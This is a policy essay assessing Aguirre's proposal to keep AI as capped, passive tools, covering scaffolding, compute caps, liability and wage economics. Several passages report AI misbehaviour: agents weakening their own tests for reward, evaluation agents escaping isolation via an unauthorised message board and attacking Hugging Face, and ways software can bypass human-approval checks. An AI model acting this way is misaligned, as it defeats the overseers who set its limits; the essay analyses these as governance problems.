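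Aguirre cites this as a developed version of his composite systems. He concedes that modular systems may take more engineering than one enormous network, but he sees an advantage in compute caps because companies that can't simply train a larger network would find the more transparent design more practical.

Drexler's model conflicts with the plan in one respect. Services that develop other services would automate AI research, and a fully automatic version would break Aguirre's suggested ban on systems that can autonomously improve themselves. To comply with the ban, people would have to commission and approve each new service, which would slow development. Current products only partly demonstrate Drexler's model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra divides hard tasks among subagents, but these are presumably general agents, not services with one bounded task.

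### Training without long-range planning

Aguirre also suggests training "myopic" systems, which are designed to plan poorly. In reinforcement learning, an agent rewarded only when a whole project succeeds can learn any step that leads to success, including secretly weakening the tests of its work. If a supervisor scores each step immediately, the agent has no incentive to take a strange step for the sake of a later reward. Google DeepMind researchers tried this in 2025 with a method called MONA. In small artificial environments, it prevented multi-step cheating that ordinary training had produced. However, the agent gets no credit for a good plan that its supervisor fails to recognise.

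He also suggests an oracle that avoids questions about what to do. That would remove much of its value, because a doctor, for example, usually wants to know which drug to give. Companies also have strong reasons to build agents instead, because customers pay for agents that can finish long tasks. Even a myopic model might gain long-range planning from the software around it, which is one reason to doubt that tool AI will remain a tool.

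### Risks that remain

Aguirre compares a tool to a chainsaw and AGI to a pet tiger. A chainsaw is still dangerous, and he concedes that Tool AI poses several serious risks besides job loss.

One risk is misuse. A rich criminal could already try to hire chemists to make a weapon, but they are hard to find and persuade. An AI with the same skills could follow almost anyone's instructions. Aguirre thinks improved versions of current safety training may be enough to prevent this, provided that responsible companies control the models and access to them.

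Another risk is impersonation, from voice scams and sexual deepfakes to fake participants in public debate. He proposes laws against AI systems that impersonate people, liability for their developers, and watermarks and records that let people trace where content came from. Watermarks work best when developers cooperate, and a scammer would look for a model that doesn't add them. Records that prove a photograph is genuine don't have this weakness, because honest photographers provide them.

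Manipulation worries him more, because companies profit from it. He expects addictive content that AI tailors to each person, and assistants that steer their users on behalf of advertisers. Rules on privacy and data may help, but he admits that society's failure to control social media "does not bode well". His deeper remedy is to give assistants a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation like a lawyer's to put the user's interests first. This is in tension with his worry about misuse, which is that a capable AI could be completely loyal to the wrong person. He would limit what assistants can do according to the risk, so an assistant would stop serving its user's interests when doing so endangered others.

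He concludes that tools are probably manageable as long as they stay comparable to the most advanced systems of March 2025. He calls those systems a "sweet spot", smart enough to understand what people want but not to plan elaborate deceptions. Several systems now on sale are more capable than those, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 are a reason to doubt that his description still fits the frontier.

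### Open weights and concentrated power

Most of these remedies depend on a company that can refuse requests, watermark its output and cut off abusive customers. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model privately and train away its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. Aguirre therefore wants strong restrictions on releasing powerful models, similar to those on details of nuclear weapons and explosives. He expects any capability to spread eventually, so the restrictions would mainly give people more time to build defences.

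The obvious objection is that a few companies or governments would then control the most powerful tools, and he fears concentrated power as much as misuse. He doubts that open models would prevent it, since Microsoft, Apple and Google still dominate operating systems despite open alternatives. That example only partly supports his point. Google's Android is built on Linux, an open system, and Google still controls most of what Android phones run. But Linux also runs most web servers, and many smaller companies build on it without asking permission. They couldn't build on the best AI models as freely if those models were available only through their owners' services.

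Aguirre would instead spread control through public AI development under democratic oversight, nonprofit developers like Mozilla, and trustworthy assistants available to everyone. Public or nonprofit ownership could preserve the safeguards without leaving all the decisions to a few corporations. He acknowledges that such institutions barely exist and that powerful incumbents may resist them. If a government restricted open weights before building these institutions, it would concentrate power and later have to disperse it despite opposition from the companies that had gained most from the restriction.

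## Whether capped tools can be combined into general agents

Ordinary software can undo the separation that Tool AI depends on. A company may sell a model that only answers questions, and a customer can then write a program that carries out its answers, saves its notes and starts more copies of it. The customer now has an agent, but the model's weights haven't changed, so a regulator has no new training run to count. If this conversion is easy and works well, every legal tool is a possible component of the systems Aguirre wants to prevent.

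### How a passive model becomes an agent

The extra software, called scaffolding, is a loop in its simplest form. A program gives the model a goal and a list of commands it may use, and the model replies with text. If the text contains a command, such as a web search or some code to run, the program executes it, adds the result to the model's input and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model writes that it has finished. A file of saved notes gives the system a memory. With a command that starts another copy of the model on part of the task, the system can run a group of agents.

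Scaffolding also makes long tasks more feasible without improving the underlying model. Aguirre points out that errors compound, so a 20-step task succeeds only about half the time if each step is 97% reliable (0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54). If a second copy of the model checks every step, catches two thirds of the mistakes and has the first copy redo them, the error rate per step falls from 3% to about 1%, and the chance of finishing rises to about 80%. For a 100-step task, the chance rises from 5% to about a third.

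Aguirre accepts much of this. In a table of abilities that AI still lacked, *Keep the Future Human* notes that language models "can be made agents via wrappers". He gave a 90% probability that combining known techniques would bring AI's agency to human level, and 5% each to scaling alone and to new methods. He also concedes that pushing one of the three properties very hard "tends to increase it in the others". This matters for scaffolds, which need a good planner, because a developer who builds a smarter oracle will usually get a model that also plans better.

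Aguirre's composite systems have the same weakness. He expects such a system to be "both highly general and highly capable", and relies on strict human control to limit its autonomy. If that control is in the software that connects the parts, anyone who can rewrite the software can remove it.

### The debate since 2012

The idea that advanced AI could remain a tool predates large language models. Holden Karnofsky, then a co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, discussed it in 2011 with Jaan Tallinn, who later co-founded FLI. He developed it the next year in a critique of the Singularity Institute, now called MIRI, which hoped to design an AGI whose goals were good for people. Karnofsky thought such a project had a more than 90% chance of ending badly, even if its designers were confident, and that they had overlooked the safer option of building AI as a tool.

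In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) described a tool and an agent as programs that both start by calculating which action would best achieve some aim given the available data. The tool then explains the action to a person, while the agent carries it out. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which compares many routes, scores them and displays the best one, and the driver decides what to do. He thought the tool should be "our default picture of how AGI will work", because nearly all software could already run this way.

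Karnofsky's argument also shows why the separation between tools and agents is fragile. If calculating an action is a separate step from taking it, a programmer can replace "explain" with "execute" as easily as the reverse. Karnofsky recognised that people racing for power might do this. He replied that they would also ignore careful theories about friendly goals, so the right response was to use security measures to stop them from launching unsafe agents. Aguirre's licences, liability rules and chip controls are roughly that kind of measure.

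Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, soon replied. *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, a 2023 forum post, summarises two of his points as "Tool AI is nontrivial" and that it isn't obviously how AGI should or will be developed. The first difficulty is explaining a plan to the user. A program that chooses how to describe a plan is optimising something, and if its score depends on the user's reaction, the best description may be misleading. If the plan is too complicated to follow, the user has to take it on trust. Yudkowsky also pointed out that much software, such as a car's stability control, acts without the user's approval.

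In the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern made the best-known argument that tools would lose to agents. Gwern argues that agents have a commercial advantage and also learn better. The commercial argument starts with Amdahl's law, by which speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the remaining steps take up more of the total time. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading decision, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the speed.

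The incentive to remove the person therefore grows as the AI improves. Suppose an AI takes 55 minutes to review a contract and a lawyer takes five minutes to approve the result. Removing the lawyer would save 8% of the time. If the AI becomes a hundred times faster, the whole process takes about five and a half minutes, and removing the lawyer would save 90% of the time.

Gwern's chess example suggests that the person's contribution also gets worse. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly chose among the program's suggestions. From around 2007, games were increasingly decided by the human partner's mistakes, including misclicks.

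The learning argument is that a system learns faster if it can choose what to look at. Suppose a line is red up to some unknown point and blue after it. Finding that point to within a thousandth of the line's length takes on the order of a thousand random samples, but only ten if the learner can always check the middle of the remaining interval. In a more realistic case, AlphaGo reached professional strength by learning to predict moves from human games, then became superhuman by playing against itself. Gwern adds that an agent can always imitate a tool by only giving answers, so with enough data the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool.

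Another argument, in *Tools want to become agents*, is that a tool that makes plans may recommend its own use as an agent. A good plan uses its owner's resources efficiently, and the AI is one of those resources, so the best plan may be to let the AI act. The tool could recommend this without any wish to be an agent. The owner would still have to accept the plan, but a useful tool would give its owner a good reason to do so.

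### Which predictions came true

Gwern's commercial prediction was right. In 2025 the major companies were putting their resources into agents, and by 2026 OpenAI's flagship was dividing hard tasks among subagents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the explanation Gwern gave nine years earlier, that companies build agents because customers want them.

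The learning prediction has a more mixed record. For several years the largest gains came from training ever larger models to predict a fixed collection of text, without the models choosing any of their data. That was closer to Karnofsky's picture. Gwern's argument fits the later period much better, because nearly all of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came from post-training and reasoning, much of which uses reinforcement learning. But most of a modern agent's knowledge still comes from predicting text.

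Gwern thought the idea that a pure predictor might contain something like an agent was mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3 could imitate one. People with goals wrote most of the text that such models train on, so a model that predicts this text well has also learned how those people plan.

Karnofsky's default picture fitted the chatbots of 2022 to 2024, which mostly answered questions and left the actions to their users. Aguirre thinks this was partly by design but largely because the chatbots weren't competent enough to be trusted with complex actions. Karnofsky had also expected that people could inspect the tool's list of options and scores, but a language model has no such list, and nobody can separate its planning from its explanations by deleting a line of code.

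Karnofsky withdrew the broader conclusion in *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About* (2016). He had supposed that AI experts had good reasons for being unconcerned, and that the difference between tools and agents was a strong candidate for one. He changed his view as he got to know the field better.

Yudkowsky was right that explanations are hard to trust. Proof checkers now partly address his worry about results that nobody can follow, but no such checker exists for medical or political plans.

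*Aren't AIs just tools?* makes the stronger claim that training AI systems to be more effective also makes them more driven. One of its examples is an OpenAI model that worked out how to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out bots. The model was resourceful, but it was trying to do an assigned task. A few such cases are good evidence that capable models find unexpected ways to do tasks, but much weaker evidence that a passive model would start acting without software that lets it.

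### How much scaffolding adds

Tom Davidson and three co-authors made an early attempt to measure these gains in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). They collected published results on techniques that developers apply to a finished model, including tools, better prompts, scaffolding and choosing the best of several answers. For each one, they estimated how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement. Most of the techniques improved performance by as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some by as much as a more than twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning a model to use them typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

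By that measure, a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP could match one at Aguirre's cap after a fivefold gain. With a twentyfold gain, 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would be enough, which is half the limit for the low-compute exemption from strict liability. These figures are not reliable for a whole model, because each gain applies to particular tasks and gains from different techniques may overlap. Davidson and his co-authors also ran no experiments of their own, and models trained to use tools in 2026 already include some of these improvements.

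A system can also make up for less training by computing more when it answers. Andy Jones measured this in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) by training many programs to play Hex and varying how deeply they searched before each move. A program with a tenth of the training compute needed about 15 times as much compute during play to be equally strong. If the same rate held for language models, a system trained with 10²⁵ FLOP would need about 225 times as much compute per answer to match one trained at the cap.

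Language models follow this pattern only on some questions. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024), Charlie Snell and colleagues gave a model extra computation to solve mathematics problems and compared it with a model about 14 times larger. The smaller model could outperform the larger one on problems it already solved some of the time, but the extra computation helped very little on the hardest problems. This supports the plan because it suggests that training roughly limits what extra computation can achieve. However, the limit rises when developers train a model on the successful answers from its longer attempts, a method Aguirre describes for recent reasoning models.

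The clearest recent evidence comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that tested GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 on its ARC-AGI-3 test, which puts a system into unfamiliar environments that people can solve. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what stays in the model's working input. The foundation considers the lower score the fair one for comparing companies.

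The 37-point difference came from software and required no extra training, so it would not show up in a count of training compute. This is only one test of one model, and both harnesses let the model act, so the result doesn't measure the change from a passive system to an agent. If a licensing inspector tests a model with simple software, the result may be far below what the same model can do with its developer's software, or with software a customer writes a year later. A test of autonomy should therefore use the best scaffolding available, and an authority should repeat it as scaffolding improves.

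### Coordination among many agents

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation with agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR reported that about 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR thought their main aim was to understand how the evaluation would score them.

Aguirre's essay had described a stage of AI self-improvement in which groups of systems develop their own "social" institutions within hours or weeks, and listed its status as "unknown". The improvised message board is a modest example of such an institution, and strong evidence that many copies can coordinate without a person arranging it. But these systems were already agents with tools, so the incident is not evidence that passive models turn into agents. It also doesn't show how much better the group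 performed than a single agent given the same computation.

The evaluation poses a problem for any rule that counts connected systems. OpenAI would presumably have described its agents as 1,200 separate systems beforehand, but that stopped being accurate once they started exchanging messages. The traffic was also too small for a limit on fast connections between chips to stop it. If each message or file averaged 10 kilobytes, the total would have been about 700 megabytes, smaller than many film files.

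### How the compute caps treat combinations

Aguirre's main defence against combinations is that the compute behind an output includes the training of every model that contributed. The result depends on how the models are related:

| Combination | Calculation | Total training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Five separately trained models of 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 5 × 2.5 × 10²⁶ | 1.25 × 10²⁷ |
| Five models fine-tuned from one base | 2 × 10²⁶ + 5 × 3 × 10²⁵ | 3.5 × 10²⁶ |
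| Any number of identical copies of one model | One model's training | No increase |

The five separate models are each far below the cap of 10²⁷ FLOP but exceed it when they work together. The five related models use 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP for a shared base and 3 × 10²⁵ each for their specialities. The base counts only once, so their total is about a third of the cap. A company could train up to 26 such specialists on one base without exceeding the cap.

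The caps therefore restrict someone who combines models from several independent companies much more than someone who specialises a single base model, which is also the cheaper method. Five separately trained models learn much of the same general knowledge, so their combined training compute probably overestimates how much more they can do together.

The five separate models also exceed only the output version of the cap. If lawmakers apply the limit to training, as Aguirre's appendixes do, no combination of finished models can exceed it, because combining them involves no new training. Choosing the simpler training limit would thus give up the plan's main protection against combining tools into general agents.

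Even the output version has a loophole. A program could send each question to just three of the five models, so that the training behind the answer totals 7.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This stays legal as long as no answer also draws on the other two models. If the system saves notes and reuses them, the training of the models that influenced those notes also counts toward the total, so the assembler has to track which models influenced which notes.

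Running more copies of a model adds no training compute, so only the plan's cap on computing speed limits them. That cap, 10²⁰ FLOP/s, applies to the combined speed of copies that exchange messages, but to each copy separately if they never communicate. If 1,200 agents each ran at 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, they would be legal as separate systems, but connecting them would bring their combined speed to 1.2 × 10²² FLOP/s, 120 times the cap.

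A regulator would have to decide how much contact makes two systems count as one. Only a significant human contribution separates them, so a person who pastes messages unchanged from one chatbot into another would leave the two connected. A strict reading of this rule could also connect any agents that read each other's posts on a public website. A workable rule would probably ignore occasional contact and count systems together when they work towards a shared goal, but the regulator would need access to their logs to prove that they share a goal.

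### Liability and passive design

The speed limit controls how large a group can be and how fast it can work, but it has little effect on whether a system is an agent. For ordinary agents, the plan has to rely on liability and on how developers design and sell their models.

The strict liability Aguirre proposes would also apply to a company that assembles an agent from other people's models. If the assembler is a start-up that can't pay for the damage, the victims could collect from the model's developer, provided a court found the developer shared responsibility. Developers would then have a strong reason to check what their customers build.

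The safe harbor for passive systems covers only those that remain passive after "modest modification," which surely includes putting a short loop around a commercial model. The licensing test for autonomy has a similar condition. Under both rules, hardly any strong general model in late 2026 could count as passive. This stops developers from using the safe harbor as a loophole, but it also leaves few legal oracles, which are one of Aguirre's main examples of Tool AI.

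A small, efficient model would keep the low-compute exemption no matter how good its scaffolding was. Aguirre also exempts end users, but someone who downloads a model and writes the loop at home that turns it into an agent is both a user and a creator, and Aguirre doesn't settle which rule applies. He gives no rule for an agent built from narrow models that each qualify for an exemption. Presumably the assembler would be strictly liable, while the makers of the parts would be liable only for negligence.

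Developers can also keep a model passive by controlling the service that runs it. A company that runs its model on its own servers can refuse to execute commands, look for automated calls that arrive every few seconds all night, and require a person to confirm each action. These measures are practical, and Aguirre's rules would give companies a reason to use them. The measures fail for downloadable models, and even with hosted models, a customer's program can imitate a person clicking "approve".

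Real human approval can also become a formality. Gwern notes that the US Air Force struggled to recruit enough people to oversee its drones, and saw signs that operational pressure was turning their oversight into a rubber stamp. A law requiring human approval would need to limit how many decisions one person may approve per hour.

Commercial demand works against all of these restraints. A firm that sold only passive models would lose customers to one that sold agents, so companies probably won't keep their models passive voluntarily. But a rule that applied to every company in a market would remove much of that disadvantage. Gwern allows that regulation or fear of rare disasters might slow or even stop the adoption of agents, though he expects the pressure for them never to disappear. His argument is weaker against Aguirre's plan, which relies on governments to enforce the choice of tools,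 than against one that relies on companies to make it. Under Aguirre's plan, the main problem is foreign developers and private users.

### Using a line on a gradient

Aguirre writes that his categories are points on continuous spectra, with independence of action ranging from passive tools to autonomous agents. A law can still separate systems that differ by degree. Governments limit driving speed and drivers' blood alcohol, although the danger increases gradually in both cases. These limits work because officials can measure the quantity, and because the limit is set some way below the level at which serious accidents become common.

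A similar rule for AI could be based on how long a system works without a person, or on the length of the tasks it can finish at a fixed success rate. METR's time horizons would be a starting point, but the tests would need harder tasks. An authority would test the assembled system with its tools, memory and copies of itself. A model sold separately would get the rating of the strongest agent that testers could build from it in, say, a few weeks.

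The duties could also increase in smaller steps. Under the essay's rules, a system loses its exemption from strict liability and enters RT-3 as soon as its last "weak" property becomes "strong". Companies would have good reason to build products just below that threshold and let customers add the rest. If insurance, audits and limits on access increased gradually with measured autonomy, companies would gain less from doing this, and small measurement errors would matter less.

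The compute cap would need a margin for scaffolding, and Aguirre's figure of 10²⁷ FLOP leaves none. Davidson's range of gains roughly implies that a government would have to set the cap between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP if it wanted no system to perform better than an unassisted model trained with 10²⁷. Even the upper figure is less than half of Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 3's training compute.

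With a safety margin and regular tests, the line between tools and agents could still keep the most capable combinations out of ordinary products. Courts could use it to determine who had taken on extra responsibility, and regulators could use it to tell when a supposed tool had become an agent. Someone might still privately assemble an agent from legal parts. The harm such an agent could do would depend on the most capable model that people could legally obtain, so the cap on individual models would matter more than the label "tool".

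## The economic case for augmenting rather than replacing workers

Customers want agents, so a government that restricts agents needs to explain why the public would be better off. On economic grounds, Aguirre argues that companies pursue AGI because it can replace workers, that tools can provide nearly all the benefits of AI without replacing workers, and that little would be lost by waiting because humanity can still build AGI later.

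### Why companies want AGI

Tools already make workers more productive and eliminate some jobs. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre says AGI is different because it "can directly, one-for-one, replace workers". He points to OpenAI's definition of AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. He also cites the start-up investor Y Combinator, which has asked founders to build agents that do a whole job instead of making employees slightly more efficient.

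"Keep the Future Human" argues that hardly anyone will pay thousands of dollars a year for a productivity tool, while an employer will readily pay that much to replace a worker. This is exaggerated, since banks pay more than $20,000 a year for a Bloomberg terminal, which gives traders data and news. But the basic point is sound. If a tool makes a $100,000 analyst 20% more productive, it is worth about $20,000 a year to her employer, while a system that does her whole job is worth up to $100,000.

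Tools can also eliminate jobs without fully replacing any single worker. If a tool makes ten accountants 25% more productive, eight of them can do the work of ten. The firm may dismiss two, or it may cut its prices and attract enough new clients to keep everyone. How many jobs survive depends on how much demand grows as the work gets cheaper.

### A model of wages on the way to AGI

Aguirre uses an economic model from Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) to argue that partial automation raises wages and full automation makes them collapse. The model divides all work into tiny tasks that differ in how much computation a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task below some level of complexity, and that level rises as computing improves. The tasks complement one another, so when machines make some of them plentiful, the remaining ones become more valuable.

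Automation therefore pushes wages both up and down. It raises output, which makes the remaining human work more valuable, but it also crowds workers into fewer tasks, which makes labour less scarce. The first effect is stronger at low levels of automation and the second at high levels. Eventually so few tasks require humans that some people have to do tasks that machines can also do. A worker then earns no more than a machine that does the same work.

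Investment can delay this, because more machines raise the value of whatever only people can do. Korinek and Suh describe the result as a race between automation and the accumulation of capital, and they simulate four versions of it:

| Scenario | Assumption about tasks | Result for wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | No upper limit on complexity; machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise with output, which grows about 2% a year |
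| Baseline AGI | An upper limit, which machines reach in 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | An upper limit, which machines reach in 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | A rapid wave, then a long tail of harder tasks | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

Whether automation makes wages collapse or lets them keep rising depends mainly on whether human work has a maximum complexity. Korinek and Suh suggest it may, because a human brain can perform only a finite amount of computation. If it does, wages collapse when machines reach that maximum, no matter how much people save and invest. If there is no maximum and enough hard tasks always remain, wages can rise forever.

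New jobs can form around the tasks that weaker AI systems can't do, but Korinek and Suh argue convincingly that new jobs wouldn't protect workers from full AGI. A Carnegie Endowment paper notes that 60% of jobs in 2018 were in professions that didn't exist in 1940. Korinek and Suh reply that new jobs recombine old basic tasks. Writing prompts for chatbots, for example, consists of defining a goal, typing, reading and judging the result. An AGI that could do all the basic tasks could do any new job as soon as the job appeared.

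### A toy economy

A toy economy, much simpler than Korinek and Suh's and not taken from their paper, shows how wages can rise and then fall. Each worker has 10 units of capital, such as machines and computers. Production consists of many equally important tasks. Machines can do a share b of them, and a unit of capital does as much of such a task as a worker would. The economy combines the tasks by the Cobb-Douglas formula, in which every task always earns the same share of total income. Output per worker is

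Y = (10/b)ᵇ × (1/(1 − b))¹⁻ᵇ

The first factor describes the capital spread over the automated tasks, and the second describes the labour concentrated on the rest. People do a share 1 − b of the tasks, so the wage is (1 − b) × Y.

| Share of tasks machines do (b) | Output per worker | Wage | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 0.2 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 6.3 | 3.2 | 50% |
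| 0.8 | 10.4 | 2.1 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 11.0 | 1.1 | 10% |

Wages peak when machines do slightly more than half the tasks, then fall almost to their starting level while output keeps rising. With 20 units of capital per worker, the wage when machines do 80% of tasks (b = 0.8) would be 3.6 instead of 2.1. But if machines could do everything, the wage would be 1 regardless of the amount of capital.

Aguirre concludes from Korinek and Suh's work that closing the Gates gives us "the productivity without the vanished human wages". In the toy economy, this is only half right, because stopping at b = 0.5 triples wages but gives up more than 40% of the output available at b = 0.9.

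The table also suggests an alternative to stopping, which is to tax the owners of capital and give the money to workers. At b = 0.9, owners receive 9.9 per worker. Transferring about a fifth of that would bring workers' income back up to 3.2 and leave owners with about two and a half times what they would get at b = 0.5. If owners reliably shared their gains, replacing workers would make everyone richer than stopping would. The economic case for augmentation therefore depends on how likely owners are to share.

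### Bargaining power

Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, argues in his 2022 essay "The Turing Trap" that people whose work AI augments remain indispensable, so they can insist on a share of what they help produce. People whom it replaces lose that power and depend on the decisions of whoever controls the technology. They may still have political power as voters, but Brynjolfsson expects that to weaken too, because economic and political power tend to go together. Workers would then have less power to enforce a promise to tax the owners later, when they needed the money most.

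He also argued that imitating human work is an unambitious use of machines. If an inventor in ancient Greece had automated every job of the time, the Greeks would have had plenty of leisure but no modern medicine. Most progress since then has come from doing things that nobody could do before.

Brynjolfsson blames tax law for some of the excessive automation, because the United States taxes wages more heavily than income from capital. The MIT economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson made a similar argument in 2023. They proposed equal taxes on hiring people and on buying equipment or software, and public funding for research on AI that extends workers' skills. A nurse with a good diagnostic assistant, for instance, could take on some work that now requires a doctor.

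These measures directly affect an employer's choice between augmenting and replacing workers, unlike Aguirre's four main measures. Under his rules, a question-answering model for lawyers could still count as an ordinary tool even if a firm used it to replace half its junior staff. A tax reform wouldn't make powerful AI safer, but it would fit easily into his plan and address a problem that licences and caps mostly miss.

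### Whether a compute cap could keep wages near the peak

The caps restrict each system, not the total amount of AI, so automation would continue under them. Companies would automate more jobs as the permitted models improved, and would find more uses for the models they already had.

To show that tools are enough, Keep the Future Human quotes the economist Michael Webb, who said that GPT-4-generation models could power 20 or 30 years of remarkable growth even if nobody trained a bigger one. If Webb is right, the compute cap would sacrifice little growth for a long time. But automation would continue during those decades. Aguirre accepts that "huge labor displacement is still probable over a period of years" even if AGI is prevented. He adds that skilled work such as interpreting law or giving medical advice may be at least as vulnerable as less skilled work.

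It would also be hard to tell when to stop automating. In the toy economy, wages peak when machines do about 54% of tasks. In an example from Korinek and Suh with the same amount of capital but tasks that are much harder to substitute for one another, wages rise until machines do about 82% of tasks and then fall by around 85%. No one knows what share of tasks machines do in the real economy now. Korinek and Suh start at 61% because it matches a labour share of income of 66%, but the same labour share would imply 34% in the toy economy.

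A government that wanted to control the share directly would have to reserve some tasks for people. Korinek and Suh call such work "nostalgic jobs" and suggest priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. With enough of these jobs, wages could keep growing even after machines could do everything. They concede that reserving the jobs may be hard to defend if machines become clearly better at them, for instance by judging cases more fairly than human judges.

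They also calculate what would happen if a government slowed automation to make wages grow as fast as possible. In the 20-year AGI scenario, it wouldn't need to act until year 14, and from then on wages would grow steadily instead of collapsing. On this model, the lost output would be small for the first few years, but if the slowdown were permanent, the economy would eventually forgo almost 100% of what it could have produced. Aguirre's ban has no end date, so how much output it would sacrifice depends on how soon somebody can show that AGI is safe.

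Korinek and Suh's extensions make the choice between augmenting and replacing workers less clear. If AI also automates research, technological progress speeds up and can raise wages even after labour is no longer scarce. If growth depends on something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, wages eventually fall even if some tasks always remain for people. Aguirre cites the simple version, in which wages rise and then collapse, but both complications seem likely to matter in practice.

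### What has happened to jobs

The most detailed evidence on AI and employment comes from American payrolls. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) studies a fixed group of firms that use the payroll company ADP and together employ 3.5 to 5 million people. It ranks occupations by how far language models could take over their tasks, then compares people of the same age in more and less exposed occupations.

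Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the 40% of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier, the gap was 15%. It comes mostly from reduced hiring rather than dismissals. Experienced workers have no comparable gap, and total employment at the firms studied rose by about 6%.

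Brynjolfsson and his co-authors also classified occupations by how people use Anthropic's Claude. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where users mostly hand tasks over to Claude, and was flat or rising where they mostly work alongside it. This is good evidence that replacing and augmenting workers affect employment differently. But Claude is used for both, so the difference must come largely from the work and how employers organise it. A licensing rule that classifies the model would treat both uses alike.

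They don't claim that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for education, it is larger in their sample than in national surveys, and some of the divergence started before ChatGPT. Other researchers think remote work is a better explanation. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, examined 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. When they estimated the effects of AI and remote work together, the remote work effect remained, but the AI effect shrank sharply and was often statistically indistinguishable from zero. The share of junior hires in Lambert and Schindler's data began to decline in early 2022, months before ChatGPT, according to Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) make the same point about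 timing in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*.

AI and remote work are difficult to separate as explanations because they both affect many of the same jobs. Aguirre's typical replaceable worker, who sits behind a computer and rarely meets outsiders in person, can usually work from home too. Forked Lightning suggests that remote work may also have made it easier to hand junior tasks to AI. But in the ADP data, the gap persists after controls for remote work and has kept widening, and remote work doesn't easily explain why the losses are concentrated where people use AI to automate. AI probably accounts for part of the gap, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much.

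Reduced hiring hasn't caused a spike in unemployment among recent graduates. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) compared the summer of 2026 with earlier summers in the US government's monthly household survey and found none, even after counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. Hiring can fall without such a spike if graduates who can't get a job in software or customer service take other work, though they could still lose pay and experience.

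The European evidence is similarly mixed. In Germany, full-time employment of 20- to 24-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by 14% between mid-2022 and early 2026, from about 279,000 to 239,000, while total employment in those occupations rose by 1.8%. ABC Color's *Los jóvenes, los primeros en notar el impacto de la IA* (2026) reports these figures from the ifo Institute, a Munich research centre. Across the European Union, ifo found that the slowdown in youth hiring was concentrated in administrative and IT support, not in journalism or law, where AI mostly complements people.

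Eurofound, an EU agency, found no disproportionate effect of AI on young people. It measured how much people in each occupation actually use AI, whereas ifo measured how much they could use it. According to Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026), the share of young new hires entering occupations with heavy AI use kept rising, from 27.7% in 2019 to 30.3% in 2025.

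Employers rarely name AI as the main reason for cutting staff. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, surveyed more than 8,000 employers in 13 countries. Kurir's *Mladi bez iskustva prvi na udaru* reports that 11% of those using AI had reduced their workforce in the previous year and 39% had expanded it. Only 9% of those that had made cuts, or about 1% of all the employers using AI, said AI was the main reason. This doesn't show that AI creates jobs, because growing firms may be more likely to adopt it. Among the employers whose cuts AI had influenced, 47% said the cuts affected early-career workers more than experienced ones, and 9% said the opposite.

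### How quickly companies can use AI

Productivity data show why better tools haven't transformed employment yet. Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported in September 2026 that AI had increased programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads hadn't risen to match. Amdahl's law can explain such a gap, because releasing software also involves deciding what to build, testing it and fixing it. If coding takes a third of the total time and becomes 2.8 times as fast, the whole process takes 79% as long, which allows only about 27% more releases. Korinek and Suh's model relies on the same complementarity between tasks.

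In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on* (2026), the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects such limits to last for decades. He and Sayash Kapoor divide technological change into four stages: new capabilities, products that use them, early adoption, and the reorganisation of work. The last is the slowest. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced steam engines with electric generators, because they kept the old layout. They needed 40 years to learn to send power wherever they wanted it and rearrange the factory around the assembly line. The change also involved new ways of training and hiring, and new labour laws.

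If organisations need decades to use the AI they already have, a cap on new models would cost the economy little during that time, which supports Aguirre's proposal. But AGI would then also take decades to replace workers, so the effect on jobs is a weaker reason for governments to hurry.

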